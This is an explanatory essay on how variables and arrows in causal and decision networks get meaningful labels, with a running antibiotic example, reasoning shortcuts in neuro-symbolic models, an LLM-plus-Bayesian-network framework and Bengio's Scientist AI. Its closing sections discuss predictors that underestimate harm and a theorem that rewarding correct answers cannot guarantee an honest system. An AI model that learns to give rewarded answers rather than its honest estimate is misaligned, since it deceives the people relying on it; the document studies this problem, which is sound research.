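A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model has a concepts-task leakage of 0.002, compared with 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model. Its score is low because it predicts the outcome directly from the image, without using its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead tests a model by shuffling the concept values among the training examples, so that they no longer carry information about the right answer. If the model still predicts well, it must be getting its information from something other than the concepts.

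The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1. Models that did this in Alshami and colleagues' tests leaked almost nothing, but they got only 9% or 10% of the object classes right.

Rounding causes an additional problem for a decision network, which uses the probability of an infection to choose a treatment. An untested patient's probability of 0.3 is high enough for treatment, but it would round down to 0, and the system would wrongly withhold the drug. The neural network therefore has to pass on a probability that encodes nothing else, and this is harder to check for a probability than for a yes or no.

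### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign, and often necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On a bird dataset with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled variables identified 73% of the birds, compared with 48% for a model without leakage. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well, and the leaky one performed better when people corrected its concepts.

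Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model's variables can be split into two parts. One part contains the information about each concept, and corrections change only this part. The other contains whatever else the model needs to predict the outcome. Training the model to predict well after corrections encourages this separation but doesn't guarantee it.

This is a good argument against removing all leakage when doing so reduces accuracy. The separation also keeps the labels accurate, since "infection" would no longer include hidden information about frailty. But the 500 extra variables are latent and uninterpretable, so a patient whose treatment depended on them would have nothing specific to challenge. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make corrections much less reliable when conditions change.

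### Labels that stay true when the system acts

A label can fit most of a hospital's records and become false when the system starts prescribing. In the earlier hospital example, doctors could tell who was infected and gave the drug to 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others. If a program learns a hidden variable from these records that is 1 for patients who got the drug, the variable matches infection in 90% of patients, so someone might label it "infection". The system then gives the drug to every untested patient. The variable is now 1 for all of them, but only 30% are infected.

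To rule this out, the relationship between the variable and the concept has to be the same for every available action a and in all the conditions k where people will use the system:

P(M | H, do(a), k) = P(M | H)

The variable in the example fails because its probability of being 1 for an uninfected patient rises from 10% to 100% when the system takes over. D1 would also detect this error, but only if one of the knobs controls the drug. Someone who only compared the variable with infection in the old records would miss the error. The result would be a reasoning shortcut, in which a model reaches correct outputs through concepts that do not match their labels.

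A label can stay correct when conditions change. If an outbreak raises the infection rate from 30% to 60%, the node's probability of 0.3 is out of date, but "infection" still means the same thing. In the experiment with the white shapes, though, the change affected what the variables measured. The shapes' position had hardly varied during training, so the model had never had to learn to ignore it.

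*GlanceNets* addresses leakage by rejecting inputs that look too different from the training examples. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the new model rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar ones, and its leakage score was about 2%. Without this filter, it leaked about as much as the ordinary model on the digits and more on the shapes (98% against 80%), so the improvement came from rejecting inputs rather than from better variables.

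A hospital could use a similar filter to stop a system trained on adults from assessing children. The filter would not help if the system's own prescriptions made a label false, because the patients would look the same as before.

Marconato and colleagues point out that a label doesn't have to be right everywhere. If a program judges whether apples are ripe, its colour variable has to be right about red apples but not about blue ones. The hospital could likewise limit its label to "infection, in adults who have not yet had an antibiotic", so that people would know when not to rely on it.

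### One label for a doctor and a patient

In the definition of alignment, the knobs represent a particular person's concepts, so a variable can be aligned for one person and not for another. The variable that failed D2 earlier would pass for a doctor who thinks about how far a patient's temperature is from normal. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that covers a surface of the body), which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient.

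A familiar word can cause more trouble than an unfamiliar one because a patient may not realise they have misunderstood it. The patient who was refused the antibiotic because flu accounted for their fever would consider flu an infection, so they would expect the probability of infection to be 100%, not 8.7%. They might contest the decision by presenting the flu test, which is accurate but doesn't support giving an antibiotic. The label "A bacterial infection that this antibiotic can treat" would have avoided the misunderstanding.

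If a variable always rises with both the doctor's concept and the patient's, and there is no noise, the doctor and patient must rank all cases in the same order. If they would rank some cases differently, the variable cannot be aligned with both concepts, whatever its label.

The doctor and the patient can still use different words. The doctor might read on a screen the bacterium's Latin name and that it is in the blood, while the patient reads in a letter that a particular germ is making them ill. Both descriptions work if they pick out the same patients. The hospital could check this by describing cases to doctors and patients, including someone with flu and someone who carries the bacterium harmlessly, and asking them which count as infected.

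The patient's description can be less detailed than the doctor's, as long as it keeps the distinctions that affect the decision. Suppose the doctor classes an illness as mild, moderate or severe, and the hospital treats moderate and severe cases. Two categories are enough for the patient if they separate mild cases from the rest. If the patient's categories are "severe" and "not severe", the hospital will seem to have no reason for treating some people who are not severely ill and refusing others.

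Marconato and colleagues note that small differences in meaning usually do little harm, since people often communicate successfully without agreeing exactly on what their words mean. They add that even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee understanding, because a reader may be distracted or overwhelmed by information.

Words for probabilities need the same care as names. In McNamee and Celona's main example, a company's head of marketing says a competitor is "quite likely" to bid higher, meaning a chance of 60% to 80%, but the president takes it to mean 90% to 95%. They also asked executives at seminars to define such words, and report that one person might take "unlikely" to mean 20% to 30% and another less than 5%. The hospital should therefore tell a patient with a negative test that the chance of infection is about 9%, not that infection is "unlikely". The threshold for giving the antibiotic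 is 20%, so a patient who took "unlikely" to mean 25% would think they should have been treated.

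## What an edge's label must satisfy

Only three of the antibiotic network's six arrows describe causes. Infection affects the test result, and both infection and the drug affect recovery. The arrow from the test to the decision shows what information is available. The two arrows into the score are part of its definition, which the hospital chose.

Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, criticized the same mixture in semantic networks, the diagrams of linked concepts that AI researchers used to store knowledge. A link called HEIGHT from John to "6 feet" means that John's height is 6 feet. Researchers drew a link called HIT from John to Mary in the same way, but it means that John hit Mary, not that John's hit is Mary. People can work this out from the words, but a program needs a rule, so Woods argued that designers cannot "leave it to the intuition of the reader".

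He also distinguished links that assert a fact, and so can be false, from links that only define what a node stands for. For example, a node with links to TELEPHONE and BLACK might record that telephones are black, or it might only represent the idea of a black telephone.

In a decision network, this distinction determines how someone can dispute an arrow. A doctor can use evidence about patients to dispute the arrow from the drug to recovery. That evidence couldn't refute the arrow from recovery to the score, so the doctor would have to argue for a different score. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) keeps definitions separate from causes. In one of its examples, a patient's temperature appears in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Neither number causes the other, so an equation connects them instead of an arrow.

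### "Direct" depends on the other nodes

An arrow from one node to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second, but only relative to the variables in the graph, as Spirtes and Scheines explain in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Adding a variable can make a direct effect indirect.

Suppose the hospital adds a node for whether an infected patient's bacteria are gone after two days. The drug clears the bacteria in 87.5% of infected patients, and 25% clear them without it. Infected patients always recover if the bacteria are gone, and 20% recover if the bacteria remain. These numbers give the same recovery rates as before, 90% with the drug and 40% without it. But the arrow from the drug to recovery disappears, because the drug now affects recovery only through the new node.

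Both graphs are correct. The drug has no direct effect on recovery in the larger graph, but that is no reason to change the smaller one. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) prove that a modeller can drop an intermediate variable without changing any predictions about the other variables, as long as nobody intervenes on it. If surgeons could drain the infection, the hospital would need the larger graph.

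### Why a missing arrow is the stronger claim

An arrow allows for a direct effect but doesn't require one. Leaving the arrow out assumes that the direct effect is exactly zero, so any direct effect, however small, would refute that assumption.

For example, there is no arrow from the test to recovery, so untreated infected patients must recover equally often whether they test positive or negative. A doctor could check this in patients with culture-confirmed infections. Suppose the quick test mainly misses mild infections, so that 80% of untreated infected patients recover after a negative test and only 30% after a positive one. The overall rate is still 40%, but omitting the arrow is wrong. If 90% still recover with the drug in both groups, its expected benefit after a negative test falls from 4.3 points to 0.9.

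A large enough study would probably find a tiny effect for almost every missing arrow. It is therefore more useful to state how large an effect would have to be to change the decision, as the earlier sensitivity analysis did for the network's numbers.

### Causes relative to decisions

Heckerman and Shachter argue that a causal claim is incomplete until someone specifies which decisions could change the cause. Their example is the claim that gender causes breast cancer. Someone might believe that altering chromosomes at conception would change the risk, but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. On this view, gender is a cause of breast cancer relative to the first decision but not the second.

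In their definition, a set of variables causes x, relative to some decisions, if changing the decisions could never change x while the variables in the set stay the same, and if no smaller set has this property. A variable the decisions cannot affect is therefore never among the causes.

The only decision in the antibiotic network is whether to give the drug, which cannot change whether the patient was infected when the nurse took the sample. Infection is therefore not a cause of anything relative to that decision. The hospital can call it a cause only relative to another decision, such as vaccinating the patient a year earlier. Heckerman and Shachter allow that decision to be imaginary.

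The arrow from infection to recovery can therefore be misleading about causes without leading to a wrong prescription. Suppose frail people catch more infections and recover less often. Some of the gap in recovery between infected and uninfected patients is then due to frailty, and vaccination would help less than one would expect from the arrow. But if the four recovery rates are still correct for patients who do and don't get the drug, the system should make the same choices as before.

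Even the direction of an arrow can depend on the available decisions. Heckerman and Shachter describe gas in a cylinder with a movable lid, where nobody can put weights on the lid and fix its height at the same time. Pressure is a cause of volume if someone can add weights, but volume is a cause of pressure if they can set the height instead.

### When records fit both directions

Infections clearly affect test results and not the reverse, but the direction of some arrows is harder to determine. Suppose a hospital finds that infected patients often have low vitamin D. The shortage might make infection more likely, or the infection might use up the vitamin.

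| | Vitamin D affects infection | Infection affects vitamin D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% have low vitamin D | 30% are infected |
| Table for the other node | 45% infected if low, 20% if normal | Low in 60% of infected and 31% of uninfected patients |
| Patients with both | 18% | 18% |
| Infected if everyone's level is made normal | 20% | 30% |

The two graphs give the same probability to every combination of infection and vitamin D, so patient records can't distinguish them, however many there are. Such graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independencies. This happens when the graphs connect the same pairs of nodes, ignoring direction, and have the same places where two unconnected nodes both have arrows into a third.

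An experiment can show whether vitamin D affects infection, which the records cannot. If the hospital corrects the vitamin D levels of a random half of its patients beforehand, and 20% of them become infected compared with 30% of the rest, vitamin D affects infection. If the rate is 30% in both groups, the arrow may run from infection to vitamin D, or something else, such as a poor diet, may cause both infection and low vitamin D. A vaccine trial that also recorded vitamin D could help distinguish these two explanations.

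Hidden common causes make the records even less informative. Spirtes and Scheines show that, if such causes are possible, any correlation between two variables is compatible with an effect of any size. The records therefore don't rule out that supplements increase infections.

Records can sometimes determine the direction when there are more variables. In the earlier example, infection and flu are independent, but among patients with a fever, having flu makes infection less likely. This pattern fits a graph in which both illnesses have arrows into fever, but not a chain from one illness through fever to the other. The inference requires the two assumptions that Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, says this kind of research usually rests on:

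- **Causal Markov assumption:** If there are no hidden common causes, each variable is independent of its non-effects once its immediate causes are known.
- **Causal faithfulness assumption:** There are no other independencies.

The earlier bet on a fair coin breaks the faithfulness assumption, because the bet affects the result even though the two are independent.

### One label for two interventions

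An arrow can point the right way between two well-named nodes and still have no single strength. Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in which total cholesterol combines HDL, which helps to prevent heart disease, and LDL, which helps to cause it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
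| High | High | High | 30% |

In one example, setting total cholesterol to "medium" leads to a 10% or an 80% chance of heart disease, depending on the mix of HDL and LDL. Someone estimating the chance from records would get a third answer, 61%, because 20% of people in the example have high HDL and 40% have high LDL.

According to Rubenstein and colleagues, this confusion affected real research. Some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite, because the diets changed different kinds of cholesterol.

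Spirtes and Scheines consider reporting the whole range of effects, averaging over the possible methods, or answering "can't tell". Reporting only one of the two values would be misleading, but a randomised trial with one diet would yield only one, and nothing in its results would reveal the problem. For a decision network, the best solution is usually to list the actual diets or drugs as actions, which avoids the ambiguity of "setting total cholesterol".

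"Total cholesterol" would easily pass the clairvoyant's test for a clear node name, since anyone can measure it, so the problem is with the arrow. In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease is 30% for both ways of reaching medium cholesterol, so the arrow to heart disease has a definite strength. But the chance of another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still 90% with one method and 20% with the other. The same node can therefore have one arrow with a clear meaning and another without.

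"Gets the antibiotic" may have this problem too. Suppose 95% of infected patients recover if they get the drug through a drip, and 70% if they get it as a pill. If four in five get the drip, the average recovery rate is 90%, the same as in the network. An untested patient has a 30% chance of infection, so the drip's expected benefit is 16.5 points and the pill's is 9. If both have a penalty of 10, the patient should get the drip but not the pill. A ward that ran out of drips and relied on the average would give patients pills whose penalty exceeded their expected benefit.

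### When a coarse model is a faithful summary

Every causal network leaves out detail, so the question is which details it can safely omit. Rubenstein and colleagues compare a detailed model with a coarse one. They call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i:

τ(P_detailed(x | do(i))) = P_coarse(y | do(ω(i)))

Here x is a state of the detailed model and y is a state of the coarse one. The function τ translates detailed states, such as the levels of HDL and LDL, into coarse ones, such as total cholesterol, and ω does the same for interventions. This is the causal abstraction condition from the previous section, which requires the result to be the same whether we intervene or summarise first. Total cholesterol fails this condition because two interventions with the same summary lead to different rates of heart disease.

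An average can meet this requirement. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, when effects are weighted sums of their causes and every cause has the same total influence, the average of the causes predicts the average of the effects. For example, the average number of bacteria across ten parts of a lung would be a faithful summary if each bacterium raised the patient's temperature by the same amount wherever it was.

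Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this definition is too easy to satisfy. In one of their examples, the first model has one variable that controls another. In the second model, the two variables are independent, but the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, although they describe different mechanisms. Similarly, a hospital that always combined the drug with bed rest could draw an arrow from the drug to rest, and its model's predictions would be correct until somebody gave the drug alone.

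Beckers and Halpern therefore propose stricter definitions. The translation of interventions has to follow from the translation of states, and the models have to agree whatever probabilities the background conditions have. The average of 90% for pills and drips fails the second requirement because it is correct only when four in five patients get the drip.

Beckers and Halpern's strictest definitions also rule out some useful summaries. An object's kinetic and potential energy summarise its speed, height and mass, but changing only the mass doesn't correspond to any single change in the energies. Beckers and Halpern still accept this summary if the allowed interventions set speed, height and mass together. A label should therefore specify which interventions it covers, such as "a seven-day course through a drip".

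A decision network can tolerate some inaccuracy. After a positive test, the expected benefit is 23 points for the pill and 43 for the drip. Both are well above the penalty, so the label "gets the antibiotic" is specific enough to justify treatment.

### What a label can add to "causes"

"Causes" gives a challenger little to work with. More specific labels make the arrow from the drug to recovery easier to test:

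| Label | What would show that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Affects recovery | Trials that find no effect in any group of patients |
| Never makes recovery less likely | One group of patients whom the drug harms |
| Helps by killing the bacteria | Infected patients who benefit although their bacteria survive |
| Raises infected patients' chance of recovery by 50 points | A trial that finds a different number |

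The claim that the drug never makes recovery less likely is an example of a sign. Wellman (1987), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Qualitative Influences*, gave signs a precise meaning. For yes/no variables, a has a positive influence on b if:

P(b=1 | a=1, x) ≥ P(b=1 | a=0, x) for every context x

A context is a combination of values of b's other parents. A negative influence reverses the inequality. In a qualitative probabilistic network, signs replace the probability tables, and *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) gives the rules for combining them:

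| Signs | Along one path | Across two parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| + and − | − | ? |
| − and − | + | − |

The question mark means that the signs alone don't determine the overall effect, as with the drug's effect on the score. The path through recovery is positive, because the drug makes recovery more likely and recovery raises the score, but the direct path is negative because of the penalty. Doctors who disagree about giving the drug may therefore agree about every sign and disagree only about the sizes of the effects.

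Signs can still settle easier choices. Wellman (2013) says in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* that they can eliminate obviously inferior plans and identify important trade-offs. If a second drug worked equally well but had worse side effects, we could reject it without exact probabilities. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (2013) also distinguishes strong influences from weak ones, so that a strong positive influence can outweigh a weak negative one.

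Writing down the signs can also expose a label that doesn't match the numbers. For example, the arrow from infection to recovery should be marked with a question mark if the effect of infection depends on whether the patient takes a drug. Suppose that without the drug, 40% of infected patients and 80% of uninfected patients recover, while with it, 90% of the infected and 80% of the uninfected do. A doctor might expect the arrow to be negative, which is true only for untreated patients. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (2012) proposes situational signs for such cases, which hold only in the network's current state. Here, the situational sign would be negative without the drug and positive with it.

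A sign doesn't show which way an arrow points. If infection raises the probability of a positive test, then a positive test also raises the probability of infection. The label also needs the word "causes", or an equivalent, to show what would happen if someone intervened.

### Naming the mechanism

A mechanism such as "the drug kills the bacteria" lets people test an arrow without waiting to see who recovers. Suppose a laboratory finds that the drug clears only 40% of infections with a new strain, instead of 87.5%. If patients still recover whenever the bacteria are cleared, and 20% of the time when they aren't, 52% of infected patients would recover with the drug and 40% without it. Even after a positive test, the drug's expected benefit would be only 9.3 points, so the system should withhold it.

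A label can also name the wrong mechanism even when the recovery rates are right. Heckerman and Shachter consider a doctor who gives patients a drug without their knowledge. The secrecy should make no difference if the drug works chemically, but the drug won't help if it works only as a placebo, because patients then benefit only when they know about the treatment. A hospital that discovered its antibiotic was only a placebo might do better with a harmless pill, an action that the original network doesn't include.

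### How much authority a disputed arrow deserves

Several graphs may remain possible even after people have made the edge labels precise. The network can choose an action by averaging over these graphs, but the hospital also has to decide what to tell patients about the causes.

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) study this problem in claims about discrimination. They use "causal authority" to mean the weight an institution gives to a causal explanation when it assigns responsibility or justifies an action. They argue that this weight should be proportional to the evidence.

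Three standard programs for discovering causes, PC, GES and FCI, returned different graphs when run on the same variables from the Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths, including some through marital status and working hours. GES also found the direct arrow from sex, but no path from race to salary. FCI found only one fully directed path to salary from the four characteristics of interest, starting at marital status, and left most of the other relationships unresolved.

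Zanna and colleagues warn against concluding from GES alone that race has no effect on pay, because a missing arrow in a learned graph means only that one method found no path among the recorded variables. The dataset doesn't directly record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education. An expert who deliberately leaves out an arrow claims there is no direct effect, but a program may leave it out because it has too little data to detect one.

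The three graphs are not equally credible, and Zanna and colleagues don't claim they are. PC and GES assume no hidden common causes, which is hard to believe about income. FCI allows for them, so its unresolved arrows are probably the best guide to what these data can show. Even its one directed path is doubtful, since higher pay might also make people more likely to marry.

Zanna and colleagues propose that institutions disclose the assumptions that matter, let people challenge a claim with plausible alternative models, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding, and match their actions to the evidence and the stakes. A document called a Causal Card would record this information and classify each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. They haven't tested whether the cards help anyone, and they give no general rule for deciding which alternative models are plausible enough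 to count. An institution could therefore make a claim look stable by leaving out graphs that contradict it.

The classification applies to a particular claim, not to the whole graph. Suppose a patient has low vitamin D and a negative test. The patient's chance of infection is 15% whichever way the arrow between vitamin D and infection points, so the system withholds the antibiotic. The hospital can defend that decision without knowing the arrow's direction. But it shouldn't tell the patient that vitamin D supplements prevent infection, because that claim is true in only one of the two graphs.

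## How labels are attached and tested in learned networks

People who build a small network by hand usually name a node before giving it any numbers. In a learned network, the name may come from an expert's comments, annotated examples, the rules of a task or a language model. Each source tends to produce its own kind of mistake.

### Names from people

Suppose a program starts with the antibiotic network and extends it whenever a doctor disagrees with a decision. The program withholds the drug after a negative test, and the doctor objects that the patient has been in contact with an infected person. The network has no node for contact, so the program adds one and names it in the doctor's words. It then asks the doctor how much more common contact is among infected patients.

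The doctor is thinking of people who live with a case, and answers that contact is four times as common among infected patients. This answer raises the system's estimate of the chance of infection after a negative test from 8.7% to 28% for patients with contact, so the system gives them the drug. But the nurses who enter the data tick "contact" for anyone who has shared a ward with a case, and sharing a ward is only 1.5 times as common among infected patients. The real chance of infection for the patients they tick is 12.5% after a negative test, which is too low for treatment, but they get the drug anyway. The program could have prevented this by asking the doctor what counts as contact before adding the node.

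Asking experts is also slow and costly, as Leonelli notes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), and experts may disagree because they have different values.

### Names from annotated examples

A neural network can learn a named concept from examples that people have marked. The hospital might train one to recognise infection using thousands of old X-rays marked "infected" or "uninfected". Few of the patients had a laboratory culture, so the hospital would base the marks on their quick test results.

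The neural network then learns to predict the quick test's result. If the test's mistakes are random, this does little harm. The test is positive for 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones, so a patient who is certainly infected gets a score of 0.8 and one who is certainly uninfected gets 0.1. The hospital can convert the scores back into probabilities of infection. If it skips this step and gives the drug to everyone with a score above 0.2, it will treat patients whose chance of infection is as low as 14%.

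The mistakes do more harm if they follow a pattern visible on an X-ray. If the quick test misses mild infections, the neural network learns to give them low scores, and no conversion can correct this. Checking the scores against more quick tests would not reveal the problem.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Annotation is expensive, so developers often train a system only on its final decisions. The simplest design is like a concept bottleneck model with fixed rules. A neural network estimates the named concepts c from an input x, such as a picture, and the rules K turn them into a decision y:

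P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c, K) × P(c | x)

Training adjusts the neural network until the decisions are right, but nothing in the training data gives the concepts' values.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its "red light" variable may come to mean "red light or pedestrian", and every stop will still be correct, since either is a reason to stop. Making the right decisions with a wrongly labelled variable in this way is called a reasoning shortcut.

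A pedestrian switches on this car's "red light" variable and may leave its "pedestrian" variable off. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is therefore that the light is red. Suppose the car then gets a new rule that lets it drive on in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, it could drive on even when a pedestrian is there. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not help, because it would be about the variable called "pedestrian" rather than actual pedestrians.

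Shortcuts are common even in this small problem. A scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. The car has to classify an empty road as "neither", or it would stop for no reason. But it can classify each of the other three scenes as any of the three combinations that make it stop. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reading the scenes. All of them make the car stop exactly when it should, but only one gives both words their usual meaning. With three possible reasons to stop instead of two, there would be 823,543 ways.

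According to Marconato and colleagues, whether shortcuts are possible depends on the rules, the coverage of the training examples, the functions the neural network can learn and the training objective. In the driving example, changing these has the following effects:

| Training | Ways of reading the scenes |
|---|---|
| Stop or go, with no scene that has both a pedestrian and a red light | 36 |
| Stop or go, with all four kinds of scene | 27 |
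| The same, and the network must be able to reconstruct the scene from its concepts | 6 |
| The same as the second row, plus emergency driving | 4 |
| The same as the second row, plus correct labels for pedestrians | 4 |
| The same as the second row, with a separate detector for each concept | 1 |
| Correct labels for both concepts | 1 |

Reconstruction forces the network to distinguish between different scenes, but the two names can still be swapped. Marconato and colleagues describe a similar swap in a program that adds two digits. Its variables for the left digit may end up representing the right one, and the sums will still be correct.

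Emergency driving is a second task, so it requires more data and another set of correct rules. The four remaining readings differ only in whether they detect a red light when there is also a pedestrian. This difference doesn't affect either task, but it would affect a program that used the red light to predict what other cars will do.

Separate detectors work here because one can look only at traffic lights and the other only at the road. An X-ray can't be divided this way because it has no separate regions for infection and frailty. Labelling both concepts is the most dependable remedy, but developers were trying to avoid that expense. Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found effective remedies that don't need a lot of annotation.

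An easier option is to have the system report how uncertain it is about the concepts. Developers can do this by training several models and averaging their predictions. If the models were spread evenly over all 27 readings, the average for a scene with only a pedestrian would give "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of two thirds each, although the car would still be certain to stop. Averaging doesn't correct the labels, but people can see from the uncertainty that they shouldn't rely on them.

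A causal graph can rule out some shortcuts because each concept has to fit several probability tables at once. Suppose a hospital gives antibiotics to infected patients and to anyone about to have surgery. A program that learns the concept "infection" from these decisions may take it to mean "infected or about to have surgery". If 30% of patients are infected and another 10% are uninfected but awaiting surgery, 62.5% of this combined group will test positive on a quick test. The network's table gives 80% for infected patients, so the wrong meaning fits badly. But if the program can re-estimate the table, it will change the 80% to 62.5%, and the table will no longer rule out the shortcut.

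Training on decisions also only weakly constrains the probabilities a system learns. With a threshold of 0.2, a system that assigned a 25% chance of infection to every patient with a positive test would prescribe correctly, although their true chance is 77%. If the drug's penalty rose from 10 to 20, the threshold would rise to 0.4 and the system would wrongly withhold the drug from these patients.

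### Language models that read the file

Much of the evidence for a decision is in letters, forms and notes. Leonelli proposes the Glassbox Framework, in which a language model reads these documents and a Bayesian network does the reasoning. People name the network's nodes in advance, and the language model matches passages in the documents to those nodes.

The framework has three layers. In the governance layer, experts, legal authorities or auditors choose the network's variables, arrows and starting probabilities, and decide who may change them. In the inference layer, the language model proposes a value for each node and the network checks whether the values fit together. If they don't, the network directs the language model to re-examine a specific point. The accountability layer records every step, so that people can appeal against a particular node or arrow.

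Leonelli illustrates this with an invented benefit application. On the first reading, the language model finds strong signs that the applicant is unemployed and weak signs of a regular income. These conflict, so the model looks again at documents such as bank statements and freelance contracts, and concludes that there is no income.

| Node | What the language model extracts | Network's check | Final probability |
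|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployed | Coherent | 0.91 |
| Income | Unclear at first, then none | Flagged, then coherent | 0.83 |
| Residency | Resident | Coherent | 0.97 |
| Contributions | 18 months | Coherent | 0.88 |
| Eligibility | (Nothing) | Inferred from the rest | 0.87 |

An applicant could use this record to dispute, for example, the 18 months of contributions. But the record leaves out the table for eligibility. If applicants had to meet all four conditions, the probability of eligibility could not exceed 0.83, the probability of the least certain condition. The network must therefore let some people qualify without meeting all four, and the applicant can't tell from the record who they are.

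The second reading could also remove an unusual but true fact. For example, someone can be unemployed and still have regular income from rent. If the language model drops the income because it doesn't fit, the record will be less accurate even though it looks more coherent.

Leonelli argues that the network should not treat extracted facts as certain. They should enter as virtual evidence, which is a likelihood ratio that shifts a node's probability without fixing its value. Suppose a patient has a negative quick test, and the language model extracts "infected" from a nurse's note with 95% confidence. The result depends on how the network uses this:

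| How the extracted fact enters | Probability of infection | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As certain | 100% | Treat |
| As a likelihood ratio of 19 (95% to 5%) | 64% | Treat |
| As a likelihood ratio of 4 | 28% | Treat |
| As a likelihood ratio of 2 | 16% | Withhold |

The ratio depends on how often the language model extracts "infected" from the notes of infected patients and of uninfected ones, and its 95% confidence doesn't measure either rate. The hospital could measure both by comparing extractions with cultures. If the language model extracts "infected" for 60% of infected patients and 15% of uninfected ones, the ratio is 4. That is too high if the nurse saw the quick test result before writing the note, because the network would then count part of the evidence twice. Leonelli considers deriving such ratios from a language model's own outputs an unsolved problem.

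The framework can fail even if the network is right, because the language model may systematically miss the passages that matter, and the network's structure would not show this. The network may also be wrong. For example, one learned from past refusals might reproduce officials' habits instead of the law. Leonelli warns that a badly specified graph gives results that are "internally coherent but normatively wrong", and that people may trust them more than a language model's bare answer because they come with an orderly record.

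Glassbox is a research proposal, and the benefit application is not an experiment. Glassbox's main advantage is that a person has defined every node, so an applicant has something specific to dispute. Relying on human definitions also limits it to subjects where people can list the relevant variables in advance.

### Sentences as latent variables

Scientist AI is a more ambitious design from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a yes/no variable for every sentence that makes a claim about the world, such as "The patient has a bacterial infection." It has no fixed list of nodes, and most of its variables would be latent. The system estimates the probability of one sentence given others.

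The training data separate facts from claims. A measurement or a proved theorem enters as a fact. Most other text enters as a record that somebody wrote it, so a doctor's note becomes "the doctor wrote that the patient is infected". When a text makes a claim, the system has to consider that the claim is true as one possible explanation for the text. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of people who write that the Earth is flat. The best explanation is that they belong to a group with false beliefs, so the system can learn from their texts without concluding that the Earth is flat.

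The same reasoning applies to the doctor's note. If doctors write "infected" for 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients, a note that says "infected" raises an untested patient's chance of infection from 30% to 79%.

For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes other sentences that might be relevant. The predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over them. It can show these sentences as an explanation, and a patient could dispute any of them.

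This design would give every latent variable a readable name. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says that each variable gets its meaning from the text that describes it. But as the renamed networks showed, the text alone cannot guarantee this, so something else has to make the system use "infection" to mean infection.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the rest of the training data will keep a system from giving a word such as "infection" a private meaning. A sentence containing the word also has to help explain measurements, paraphrases, translations and texts by many different authors. With a private meaning, the system would need a more complicated account of all these records, and the training favours simple explanations.

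This is a good argument for common words. Training a car only to stop and go provides almost no evidence about what "red light" means, but ordinary text contains many sentences about red lights that make no sense if the words also cover pedestrians. The argument is weaker for claims that people rarely write about or can't check, such as what somebody secretly intended. It is also still an assumption that the variables will keep their meanings. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hard, Bengio said he could not "completely rule out" that the meanings would drift. He suggested checking them against an ordinary language model's use of the same words.

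The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error at the start, and the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect the product to be tiny, but say that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. The theorem measures harm using the ideal predictor's probabilities, so it doesn't test whether a trained system gives the word "harm" its intended meaning.

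There is little experimental evidence about the labels so far. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that separates facts from claims must do, but they do not give a finished algorithm for it, and they leave tests of their assumptions about meaning to future work. An experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page found that existing language models can often detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity, but it did not test the labels. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers were still building the system.

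*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* calls the plan "not doable". The interviewer for 80,000 Hours objected more specifically that people could easily turn the predictor into an agent by asking which action would achieve a goal. Bengio agrees that they could, and is trying to design such an agent with similar safety guarantees.

### An impossibility theorem

A system can have a correct label for a variable and still give wrong answers about it. Friedl and colleagues study this problem using causal influence diagrams. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable value under the system's own model, given what the system observes. They ask whether rewarding correct answers can guarantee an honest system.

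Suppose the hospital trains a system to say whether patients are infected, and rewards it when its answer matches a laboratory culture. During training the culture is always right. Later, a new strain appears that doesn't grow in the laboratory. An honest system would report infections with the new strain if it had enough evidence of them, but a system that had learned to predict the culture would answer "uninfected". Both systems would have given the same answers throughout training, so they would have received the same rewards.

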